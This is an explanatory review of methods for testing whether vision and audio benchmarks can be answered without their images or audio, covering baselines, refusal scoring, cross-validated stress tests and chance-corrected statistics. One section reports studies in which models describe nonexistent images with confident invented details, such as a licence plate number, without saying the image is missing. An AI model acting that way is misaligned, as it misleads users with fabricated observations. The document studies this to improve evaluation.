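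The shift can also go the other way. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Given black images, the model chose "supports" far too often and almost never chose "contradicts". It also justified its answers with scenes that weren't there, such as a person washing dishes at a sink. It seems to have treated the sentence as a description of the image.

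Noise and black areas may affect a model differently. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) added an "unknown" option to their questions. Gemma-3-12B chose it 78% of the time when they blended each image with 75% noise, 9% of the time when they blacked out three quarters of the image, and never in the condition they label "no image". Part of the gap between 78% and 9% is reasonable, because a quarter of the blacked-out image was still intact. Never choosing "unknown" in the "no image" condition is harder to defend, because it is the right answer when there is no image.

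*When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) added five seconds of silent audio to each question in text benchmarks that need no audio, such as the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% on GSM8K both with and without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong, about half in each direction. Phi-4-Multimodal lost 2.6 points on a science test, where 15.7% of its answers switched. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the models picked their most likely output at each step. Longer silences hurt performance more.

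Li and colleagues also compared silence with noise. For both models on both tests, fewer answers changed between silence and noise than between silence and no audio. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B changed 5.7% of its answers between silence and noise, and 10.2% between silence and no audio. Judging by these results, silence is more like noise than like no audio.

An error of two or three points is tolerable in an overall score that is 20 points above chance. It is a bigger problem when someone uses the run to decide which individual questions to delete, because running the model on silence could lead them to wrongly keep or delete one question in ten.

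### Asking for a guess

A model asked about a missing image may say that it can't see one. Evaluators usually handle this by telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that these instructions can hide part of the problem.

One study tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). One condition used the normal prompt, which asks for an answer based on the image, with no image attached. The other added the sentence "However, the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess and give its reasons. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher with the normal prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the guess prompt in five, and the same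 with both in two.

Asadi and colleagues believe that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text of the question. Otherwise it behaves as if it had an image and invents one that fits the question, which they call a mirage. It then draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. If they are right, benchmark designers who follow the common practice of screening questions with a guess prompt will miss some that a model can answer without the image.

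The result matters for anyone running this baseline, but the explanation is less certain because the guess prompt both announced that the image was missing and asked for written reasons. The added sentence also conflicted with an instruction in the same system prompt to use the image. A third condition that asked for reasons without the announcement would help separate these effects. The comparison also involved only one model.

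Phantom-0, a test by Asadi and colleagues, provides better evidence that models often proceed as if an image were there. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, all about images that don't exist, such as what the license plate in the picture says. The researchers sent the questions with no other instructions and used GPT-5 to grade the replies. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

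The rate also depended on wording that many evaluations include. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Models in chat apps noticed the missing image more often than the same models accessed through the API, but they no longer did so once the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". All of these models are from 2025, so current models could have quite different rates.

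By contrast, Zang and colleagues' text-only models often declined to answer MuChoMusic's standard prompt because they had no audio. The researchers got answers only after adding "You must guess one, even if you did not hear the audio." Without that instruction, they would have had no usable baseline, and the test might have seemed resistant to guessing.

The two studies used different kinds of models and different prompts. Zang and colleagues' language models could not receive audio, while GPT-5.1 accepts images and normally gets one with such a question. Asadi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts already included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer", which leaves little room to decline. A guess prompt recovers points that a model would lose by refusing, but it may lower the score on questions that the model would have answered without it. It therefore makes sense to start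 with the normal prompt and use the guess prompt only for questions that the model refuses.

The prompt should also omit the benchmark's name. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt identified the dataset. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn a dataset's patterns from copies in their training data.

### Refusals

Some models still refuse to answer. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every one of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about whether a finding was present. When given the cat image, it usually replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Refusing is the right behavior for a medical assistant, but it means the baseline run doesn't measure how easy the questions are to guess, so the evaluator needs another model or prompt. Sometimes no prompt works. Zang and colleagues never got the audio model OpenMU to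 answer MuChoMusic questions with noise in place of the music.

When a model refuses only some questions, the scoring rule matters. MedGemma-27B-text declined 251 of the 2,548 X-ray questions and got about 1,270 of the rest right. There are three ways to turn this into a score:

- Leaving out the refusals gives 55.3%, the figure that Lotfinia and colleagues use.
- Counting them as wrong gives 49.8%, which they also report.
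- Giving each refusal the half point that a random guess would earn on average gives 54.8%.

The first score is above the 52.0% for always answering "no" and the second is below it, so whether the model beats the constant answer depends on how refusals are scored. The scoring also changes the gap between this model and those that see the image. Gemma-4-26B, which rarely refuses when it has the X-ray, leads MedGemma-27B-text by 13.5 points if refusals are left out and by 17.5 if they count as wrong.

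Counting refusals as wrong makes a benchmark look harder to guess than it is, because the model could have picked an option at random. Leaving them out can distort the score in either direction, since models don't refuse at random. All 251 refusals here were on questions asking whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, and the model did worse than average on the questions of this type that it answered. Giving each refusal chance-level credit avoids both problems and is the best rule for the main text-only score. The number of refusals should appear next to that score so that readers can apply a different rule.

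### Extracting the answer

A program has to find the chosen option in the model's reply, and simple programs make many mistakes. Foo and colleagues collected 185 replies from two audio benchmarks whose format was likely to cause such mistakes, and had people judge which option each one chose. The benchmarks' official text-matching method agreed with the people in 26.0% of cases, and a language model acting as judge agreed in 97.2%. Because the replies were chosen to be difficult, these rates don't apply to replies in general. But text matching tends to penalize long-winded correct answers, and models may well give more of those when they have to explain that they are guessing. That would lower the text-only score most and make the image or audio seem to contribute more than it does.

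Foo and colleagues extract the answer with a fixed pattern where possible and pass only the remaining replies to the judge. This takes little compute and limits the errors the judge can introduce.

Replies to yes-or-no questions can also be hard to score. Sadanandan and Behzadan searched replies for keywords and had to exclude between 3.2% and 8.7% of them, depending on the model. The excluded replies included hedges ("possibly"), refusals, and contradictions such as "Yes, there is no pneumothorax."

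A model can also stop before it gives an answer. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave no final answer to 152 of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions, in 150 cases because it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens (word pieces). With a limit of 8,192, it answered nearly all of them, but its accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Missing images can make this problem worse. Asadi and colleagues had to lower GPT-5's reasoning effort from "high" to "medium" for runs without images because it sometimes reasoned in endless loops. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two settings on the datasets they checked, but a report of the results should still mention such a change.

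Another method, used by Ma and colleagues, is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token and take the highest. This avoids refusals, and there is no need to extract an answer from generated text. But it produces a letter even when the model has no basis for choosing one, and the choice may reflect a preference for that letter.

### A default protocol

For most benchmarks, the following procedure is a reasonable default:

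1. Run the model under test with no file attached. Keep the prompt, the settings and the token limit the same as in the normal run. The prompt should require exactly one answer and mention neither the missing file nor the name of the benchmark.
2. If the model can't run this way, use a black image or silence of the original length. Repeat the run with noise, and report both scores.
3. Ask again about any refused questions with a prompt that requests a guess. Report the score before and after this step, and credit the remaining refusals at the chance level.
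4. Run a strong language model on the same questions in the same way.
5. Extract the answers from all runs with the same program, and read a sample of at least 50 replies from each run to check it.
6. Run the normal condition twice. The share of answers that change between two identical runs shows how much of any other change could be chance.

In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, Kimi K3 gave different answers to the same image in 79% of cases, so a changed answer after removing the image doesn't show that the model was using it. For three of the other four models in that comparison, the rate was 12.5% or lower.

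### Signs of a faulty run

A score clearly below chance is the most common warning sign. Foo and colleagues list 20.0% for the backbone of Voxtral-Mini-3B on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro, where chance is 25.9%. That part has about 4,600 questions, so random guessing would typically score within a point of chance, and bad luck can't explain a shortfall of almost six points. The model may have refused some questions, given answers that the scorer couldn't parse, or favored an option that is seldom correct. The first explanation to rule out is that the designers chose distractors that fool language models, in which case a score below chance can be genuine.

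An evaluator should also count how often the model gave each answer. As described earlier, two of Ma and colleagues' models scored 21.9% on PMC-VQA without images, exactly the share of questions with the answer A. Their method rules out refusals as the cause. A likely cause is the prompt, which ends with "A" as an example of the required output. Removing the example and shuffling the options would show whether the models had been copying it. Until that is done, the 21.9% score shouldn't count as evidence that the questions are hard to guess.

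Finally, if nearly every answer is the same with and without the image or audio, it may never have reached the model in the normal run. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* reports its blank-image test for only one of its small models, because that was the only one whose image input passed a basic loading check. Asking the model to describe a few images or recordings takes a minute and will catch this error.

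## Training a text-only model to find hidden patterns

Many CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects in a picture is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. This pattern is hard to predict from general knowledge, but a text-only model trained on a few dozen of these questions with their answers could get most of the others right without an image.

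A language model can score about the same on two benchmarks before it is trained on their text, even if training would raise its score much more on one than on the other. MMStar, a vision benchmark, excludes questions that language models had answered correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2-7B scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so both looked hard to guess. After training on each benchmark's text, it scored 29.5% on MMStar and 39.1% on VSI-Bench, using questions it had not been trained on.

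### The test-set stress test, step by step

Most multimodal benchmarks come without a training set, so Brown and colleagues train on the test itself. Their method, k-fold cross-validation, works like this with k = 5:

1. Remove the images or videos and split the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions, so each fold has 1,026.
2. Fine-tune a language model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds. Brown and colleagues use Qwen2-7B and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.
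3. Run the fine-tuned model on the fifth fold and score each answer.
4. Start again from the original model with a different fold held out, until every question has a score.
5. Score the original, untrained model on all the questions by the same rule.

Each question x gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numeric question, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. The overall score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Subtracting the untrained model's score from this average shows how much the model learned from the test.

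The same subtraction works for single questions. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.3 before training and 0.9 after, it learned something from the other folds. If the probability is 0.9 both times, the model could already answer the question before training.

The average probability a model gives to correct options can differ from its accuracy. A model that gives 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of three others scores 0.4 on that question by probability, but 1 by accuracy, which counts only its top choice. On MMMU, training lowered the average probability by 0.7 percentage points but raised accuracy by 5.4.

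On one H200, a data-center GPU, the whole procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench and 14 minutes for MMMU, so computing time is no reason for a benchmark's designers to skip it.

### How much the model learned

The table gives Qwen2-7B's scores before and after training, in percent. The gains come from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
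| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numeric | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |

These figures are from a revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, reported a much larger gain on CV-Bench, from 40.1 to 73.4. The revision also gives the chance level for CV-Bench as 41.8%, averaged over each question's options, rather than the 33.3% quoted earlier.

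The two benchmarks with large gains, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, build their questions from templates. The wording hardly changes from one question to the next, which probably makes it easy for a model to learn how the answer depends on the objects named. On VSI-Bench, giving the most frequent answer for each task scores 34.0%, so roughly half of the 17.9-point gain only brings the model up to this constant-answer baseline, while the other half requires learning finer patterns.

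A text-only test that trains the model on the benchmark can't replace one that doesn't, as MMMU shows. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from training on MMMU's text, but GPT-4o, with no such training, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Its success must come mostly from what it had learned in earlier training. A small gain from training on the benchmark is also only a lower bound on what can be learned from the text, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

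Part of the gain from training can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these answers chance-level credit. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to about 18.4, but the extra five points would have come from format rather than patterns in the answers. The gain on CV-Bench also varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the training or changed the folds, so small differences in gain between benchmarks don't mean much.

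### Keeping related questions together

Random folds can put one question about a video in the training set and another about the same video in the test set. Suppose the correct answer to the training question is that a door, a sofa, a lamp and a clock appear in that order. A model trained on that answer can work out much of the answer to a test question about the order of the sofa, the clock and a table. But a model under evaluation isn't given the first answer, so it can't do this.

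The remedy is to keep all the questions about one scene in the same fold. On VSI-Bench, this lowered the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to new scenes. A simpler model, described below, dropped from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly on questions about order of appearance. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without grouping by scene. The grouped score is the better estimate of what a model could learn from other data of the same kind.

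*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses grouped folds to check VAD-R, a benchmark that tests whether models detect that an image doesn't contain the answer to a question. Its method takes less compute than fine-tuning because it trains only a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal vectors of an unchanged model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe tries to predict whether each question is unanswerable, using only the question. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 50% is chance.

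The probe scored 48.05% on VAD-R, but 100.00% and 99.77% on two parts of an older benchmark, MM-UPD. The unanswerable questions in MM-UPD were made by removing options or using standard templates, and the probe could recognize these patterns. The lower score on VAD-R suggests that its text contains fewer such patterns, though the probe had only 300 questions to learn from.

In one part of another benchmark, TUBench, the designers masked parts of the images to make the questions unanswerable. An image-only probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the masks alone, with an AUROC of 100.00%. Because this flaw is in the images, no text-only baseline could have found it.

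### A simpler model that explains itself

A fine-tuned language model gives a score but doesn't show which patterns it used. Brown and colleagues therefore built a second version of the stress test with a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-chosen features, such as the object named in the question, the number of options, and the average correct answer for that object in the other folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor. With random folds, it scored 56.1% on CV-Bench and 43.0% on VSI-Bench.

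The forest is most useful on VSI-Bench's object-size questions, which ask for an object's longest dimension in centimeters. It scored 61.4% without video, while always giving the most frequent answer scored 29.9% and the best of the 15 models in *Thinking in Space* scored 64.1% with video. Nearly all the forest's predictive power comes from one feature, the average log size of that kind of object in the other folds. The benchmark's dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so 90 is almost always a good answer, whereas the average for ceiling lights is of little use because they average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A designer can remove the dishwashers or find objects whose sizes vary more.

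However, the forest can't show whether a shortcut is specific to the test. A language model might give the right size for a dishwasher before any training on the benchmark, but the forest gets all its information from the other folds, so it has no untrained version to compare with. It also needs new features for every benchmark, which is practical only when the questions follow templates. Finally, it explains only its own predictions, and a multimodal model that gets the same question right may have used the video.

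Hand-made features can also leak the answer. Suppose a feature records how often the correct answer to the held-out question is also correct for the same pair of objects in the other folds. The program has to look up the correct answer to compute the feature, so the forest receives a hint that no real system would have. Brown and colleagues excluded several features of this kind. To check for such leaks, they suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of that fold's features change.

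The two versions give similar overall results but often differ on individual questions. Brown and colleagues used each version to select the most suspicious questions in VSI-Bench. Of the 200 selected with the language model, 68 were among the 1,000 selected with the forest, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The difference may be partly because they ranked the language model's questions by its gain over the untrained score and the forest's by s(x) alone. But replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, also changed the ranking considerably (the correlation was 0.58). The overall score is therefore more reliable than the bias scores of individual questions, which designers may want to use to decide which questions to remove.

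### The ReXVQA super-guesser

If a benchmark has a training set, researchers can train a text-only model on it and evaluate the model on the whole test set. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays, and call the trained model a "super-guesser".

In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o turned radiologists' reports into bullet points and then wrote questions from them, without access to the X-rays. Seven automatic checks covered criteria such as missing fields, the depth of reasoning required and agreement with clinical guidelines, but none tested whether a question could be answered without the X-ray. The same procedure produced the training and test questions, and the mix of tasks is almost identical. For example, questions about which findings are absent make up 36.5% of the training set and 37.6% of the private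 test set. Any pattern in how GPT-4o worded the correct answers or invented distractors is therefore likely to be in both sets.

The super-guesser is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single desktop computer, making three passes over 100,000 of the training questions with the images removed. The original model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions. After fine-tuning, it ranked first on the held-out test, ahead of all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

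It also wrote the explanations that ReXVQA asks for, and some were impossible to tell apart from the reference explanations.

The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds, because the human scores that Pal and colleagues report come from three doctors still training in radiology. They answered questions on 200 cases and scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, an average of 70.9%. With so few cases, each score has a margin of error of about six points. The doctors also hadn't first studied 100,000 of GPT-4o's questions, which might have helped them notice some of the same patterns.

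### Is it fair to train on the benchmark's text?

The residents' disadvantage illustrates a general objection to trained baselines. A text-only model trained on thousands of answers from the same benchmark has an advantage over a multimodal model trained on none of them. If the text-only model scores higher, that may only be because of this training.

The objection is correct if someone uses the trained text-only model's score to judge a particular model. InternVL2.5-26B scores 45.3% on VSI-Bench with video and 32.5% without it, so video adds 12.8 points. Its score with video is only 2.6 points above the trained text-only model's 42.7%, and that gap understates how much it gains from video.

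But the trained baseline is meant to judge the test, so the advantage is deliberate. Brown and colleagues call their score a stress test for designers, not ordinary model performance. If a text-only model can score 42.7% on VSI-Bench questions it hasn't trained on, then the text contains enough patterns to reach that score, whether or not any current model uses them. A score of 42.7% therefore can't by itself show that a model understands space.

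After fine-tuning on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7% without video, slightly above the stress test's result. The training questions covered different scenes and did not include the test's answers. Developers who generate training data the same way as a benchmark can therefore teach a model its patterns without cheating.

If a multimodal model has been fine-tuned on questions from the same source as the test, the fair comparison is with a text-only model fine-tuned on the same questions, preferably with the same text backbone and settings. Both models have then had the same chance to learn patterns in the text, so any lead the multimodal model has must come from the images. A text-only model without this fine-tuning would be too weak a baseline, because part of the multimodal model's lead would come from patterns it learned from the text.

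*NepOOC-M* (2026) makes this comparison on a Nepali-English benchmark for detecting captions that misrepresent their images. A text-only model, mBERT, scored 94.65 on macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the labels. The same model joined to an image encoder and trained on the same data scored 94.56. That score might have looked like a success for multimodal training if the baseline had been the untrained model. Swapping the test images or blacking them out changed at most one of the combined model's 228 predictions, which confirms that it made almost no use of them.

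That last check is necessary because two models can reach the same score in different ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar and Murali, 2026) compared two medical models trained by reinforcement learning, one on text alone and one on text with images. Both scored 63% on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, when they had the images, so training with images did not improve accuracy on it. With blank images, the text-trained model kept 81% of its performance, which means most of its score did not depend on the images' content.

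By this standard, the super-guesser would be a fair baseline for a multimodal model fine-tuned on ReXVQA's training questions, and such a model should have to outscore it. When the super-guesser outscores a model that never trained on those questions, the result shows only that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. Asadi and colleagues likewise say they don't claim that models never use images.

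It is often unclear which of these cases applies, because ReXVQA's training questions are public and companies seldom disclose all of their models' training data. For a model with undisclosed training data, the trained text-only score is still worth reporting beside the model's own score without images, as a warning of how high a model trained on the benchmark could score from its text alone.

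## Comparing the scores and reporting them

After a text-only run, each model has two scores on the benchmark, one with the image or audio and one without. The modality gap is the first score minus the second, in percentage points. The retention ratio is the second score divided by the first. Foo and colleagues call this ratio the text-prior rate, and Asadi and colleagues call it the mirage score.

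The ratio is easy to misread because it treats lucky guesses as points earned from the text. A model that learns nothing from the text of a four-option test still scores about 25% without the input. If it scores 50% with the input, its retention ratio is 50%, and if it scores only 35%, the ratio is 71%. The remedy is to subtract the chance level, c, from both scores before dividing:

chance-corrected retention ratio = (score without input − c) / (score with input − c)

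### Two audio models on MMAU

Foo and colleagues' results for two audio models on MMAU's test-mini show how much the correction matters. The chance level is 25%.

| | DeSTA-2.5 | Audio-Flamingo-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score with audio | 65.2 | 75.0 |
| Score without audio | 28.1 | 60.9 |
| Modality gap | 37.1 | 14.1 |
| Retention ratio | 43% | 81% |
| Points above chance with audio | 40.2 | 50.0 |
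| Points above chance without audio | 3.1 | 35.9 |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 8% | 72% |

DeSTA-2.5 scores 28.1 points without audio, but guessing alone would earn 25 of them, so its uncorrected ratio of more than two fifths overstates how much of its score comes from the text. Correcting for chance changes Audio-Flamingo-3's ratio much less, because its score without audio is far above chance. Audio-Flamingo-3 looks about twice as dependent on text as DeSTA-2.5 when the ratios are uncorrected, and about nine times as dependent when they are corrected.

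The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its score is then k + (1 − k)c, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c). Dividing k without the input by k with it cancels 1 − c and gives the corrected ratio. For Audio-Flamingo-3, k is 67% with audio and 48% without. Real models also rule out some options before they guess, so these values are estimates.

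Chance accuracy, c, cancels out of the modality gap but still limits how large the gap can be. A model that goes from guessing to a perfect score gains 75 points if every question has four options and 50 if every question has two. Dividing each gap by 1 − c makes gaps from different benchmarks comparable.

### Getting the chance level right

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the corrected ratio to a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. The table shows the results, in percentages, for four of the benchmarks they checked, using only multiple-choice questions.

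| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Ratio | Corrected ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 83 | 27 (9 to 45) |
| MathVerse | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 85 | 66 (57 to 74) |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76 | 0 (−42 to 34) |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 47 | −3 (−11 to 5) |

BLINK and MathVerse look equally easy to answer without images, but their scores differ after correction for guessing. On MMVP, where every question has two options, guessing accounts for all of the apparent 76% retention.

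The corrected ratio depends on the chance level used. Foo and colleagues use 25% for MMAR, another audio benchmark, but *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) notes that 17.1% of MMAR's questions have only two options. If all the others have four, the chance level is 29.3%. The same paper lists 33.0% for random choice, after cutting longer lists of options down to four. The eight models that Foo and colleagues tested average 56.5% on MMAR with audio and 34.2% without, an uncorrected ratio of 61%. The corrected ratio is 29% if the chance level is 25%, 18% if it is 29.3%, and 5% if it is 33.0%.

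The effect of the assumed chance level is even clearer on HallusionBench. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, which puts chance at 50%, but an evaluator can also treat the answers as free text, for which Ye and colleagues set chance at zero. Their model's ratio is 79% if chance is zero and −26% if chance is 50%, and they report both.

When a model scores close to chance even with the input, the corrected ratio divides by a number close to zero. On one set of multiple-choice questions with a chance level of 26.8%, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images, and its corrected ratio was −244%, with an interval from about −1,800% to 650%. Gemma-3 scored 13.5% on the same questions, which is below chance, so its ratio is meaningless. The gap does not have this problem, so it should always be reported, along with the corrected ratio when the full score is well above chance.

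Subtracting chance also changes the interpretation of one of Asadi and colleagues' findings. In every combination of model and benchmark they tested, the score without images was larger than the number of points that images added. On MMMU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, so the images added 28.1 points. But if these questions have four options, as the paper describes, guessing would earn 25 of the 47.9 points. That leaves 22.9 points for the text, fewer than the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the text adds 19.6 points above chance and the images add 36.4. The arithmetic behind the finding is correct, but on this benchmark the finding depends on crediting the text with points that guessing would earn.

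### Measuring a claimed improvement

Developers often report that a new training method raised a model's score on a vision or audio benchmark. To find how much of the gain depends on the input, an evaluator can run the model without the input before and after training, and subtract:

input-dependent gain = gain with the input − gain without the input

The change in the modality gap equals what *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* calls the Audio Gain minus what it calls the Silence Gain. Among the models trained for that study, the largest Audio Gain on MMAU was 14.8 points. The same model had a Silence Gain of 11.2 points, so its modality gap grew by 3.6 points.

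The subtraction can make training look worse for perception than it was. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a test from the audio and never guesses. Training then teaches it to answer 30% of the questions from the text, spread evenly over the test, and doesn't change how well it uses the audio. Without audio, its score rises from 0% to 30%. With audio, it rises only from 60% to 72%, because the model could already answer most of those questions from the audio. The input-dependent gain is −18 points, although perception hasn't changed. A small or negative result therefore means that the higher score isn't evidence of better perception, but it doesn't show that perception got worse.

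The subtraction can also overstate how much training images contribute. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with diagrams. Its score on new problems rose by 23.8 points with the diagrams and by 1.9 points with gray canvases in their place, so 21.9 points of the gain depended on seeing a diagram during the test. They then repeated the training with a gray canvas in place of every diagram. This model gained 12.5 points when tested with real diagrams, about half the original gain. With a larger model, the share was 78%. A claim that training on images improved a model's ability to see therefore needs a second control, the same training without the images.

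### The item-level table

Sorting the questions by whether a model gets them right in each condition shows which ones it needs the input for, which two overall scores don't show. This table gives the averages for Foo and colleagues' eight models on test-mini, as percentages of all questions. Some cells were calculated by subtraction from their published figures.

| | Right without audio | Wrong without audio | Total |
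| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right with audio | 39.5 | 29.1 | 68.6 |
| Wrong with audio | 5.1 | 26.3 | 31.4 |
| Total | 44.6 | 55.4 | 100.0 |

The modality gap is the difference between the two cells where the results disagree, 29.1 − 5.1 = 24.0 points. Foo and colleagues call the questions in the top row "text-solvable" and "audio-needed", and those in the bottom row "audio-harmful" and "unsolvable".

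These names are too strong, because lucky guesses put some questions in the wrong cells. For example, suppose a test has 100 four-option questions. A model can answer 60 of them without guessing when it has the audio, and 20 of those 60 when it doesn't. In both cases, it guesses on the rest.

| Result | What the model knows | What the table shows, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right in both conditions | 20 | 32.5 |
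| Right only with audio | 40 | 37.5 |
| Right only without audio | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wrong in both conditions | 40 | 22.5 |

Of the 40 questions that the model needs audio to answer, it guesses 10 correctly without audio, and these move to the first row. It also guesses twice on each of the 40 questions that it can't answer either way. On average, it gets 2.5 of these right both times, 7.5 only with audio, 7.5 only without audio, and 22.5 neither time. More than a third of the apparently text-solvable questions are therefore luck. The totals can still be corrected by subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score. The model scores 70% with audio and 40% without, so its corrected ratio is 15/45, or 33%. This matches the true ratio, because the model can answer 60 questions with audio without guessing, and 20 of those without audio.

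By the same calculation, the models in Foo and colleagues' study can answer about 26% of MMAU's questions without audio or guessing, not 39.5%. If the models guessed independently in each run, 7.9% of the questions would fall in the "audio-harmful" cell, more than the 5.1% observed. That cell is therefore not evidence that the audio caused errors. It is probably smaller than expected because a model that is guessing often picks the same option in both runs.

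Anyone who wants to label individual questions should repeat each condition several times with the options in a different order. A random guesser gets a given four-option question right four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. López and colleagues use a strict version of this test, the correctness rate, which is the share of questions that a model gets right in every version of the benchmark. Kimi-Audio averaged 63.8% on MMAU over all 24 orders of the options, but got only 33% of the questions right in all 24. This rule also excludes questions that a model can answer but gets wrong once.

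It also helps to read the questions that a model answers correctly without images. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Korean, describes a manual check of the 60 that GPT-5-Mini got right this way. Some had enough clues in the text to give away the answer. A designer can fix those questions and leave alone any that the model guessed by luck.

### How certain the scores are

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. For a score p on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. Audio-Flamingo-3's 75.0% on test-mini's 1,000 questions therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. DeSTA-2.5's 28.1% without audio is significantly above 25% (p-value about 0.02), but it isn't significantly above the 25.7% that López and colleagues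 list for random choice on MMAU.

Questions about the same image or recording aren't independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for a model's tendency to do well or badly on a whole group of related questions. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The ordinary standard error could also be too small on video benchmarks with ten questions per clip.

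Both scores in the modality gap come from the same questions, so an evaluator should analyze the difference question by question. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the input, and d the share it gets right only without it. The gap is b − d, and its standard error over n questions is √((b + d − (b − d)²)/n). For a model with the average MMAU results above, the standard error is 1.7 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different questions would give 2.2 points.

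McNemar's test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. It ignores questions with the same result in both conditions, since they don't contribute to the gap. If the input made no difference, each remaining question would be equally likely to be right only with the input or right only without it. With B questions of the first kind and D of the second, the test statistic is (B − D)/√(B + D), and values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. For example, if a model gains 2 points from the input on a 1,000-question test, with B at 60 and D at 40, the statistic is 2.0, which is borderline. If B is 160 and D is 140, the gap is the same but the statistic is only 1.2, because a difference of 20 questions is more likely to arise by chance when more answers change.

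A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the gap and also works for the corrected ratio, which has no simple formula for its error:

1. Draw n questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep each question's two results together.
2. Calculate the gap or the ratio for this sample.
3. Repeat 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

If several questions share an image, the first step should draw images instead, with all their questions.

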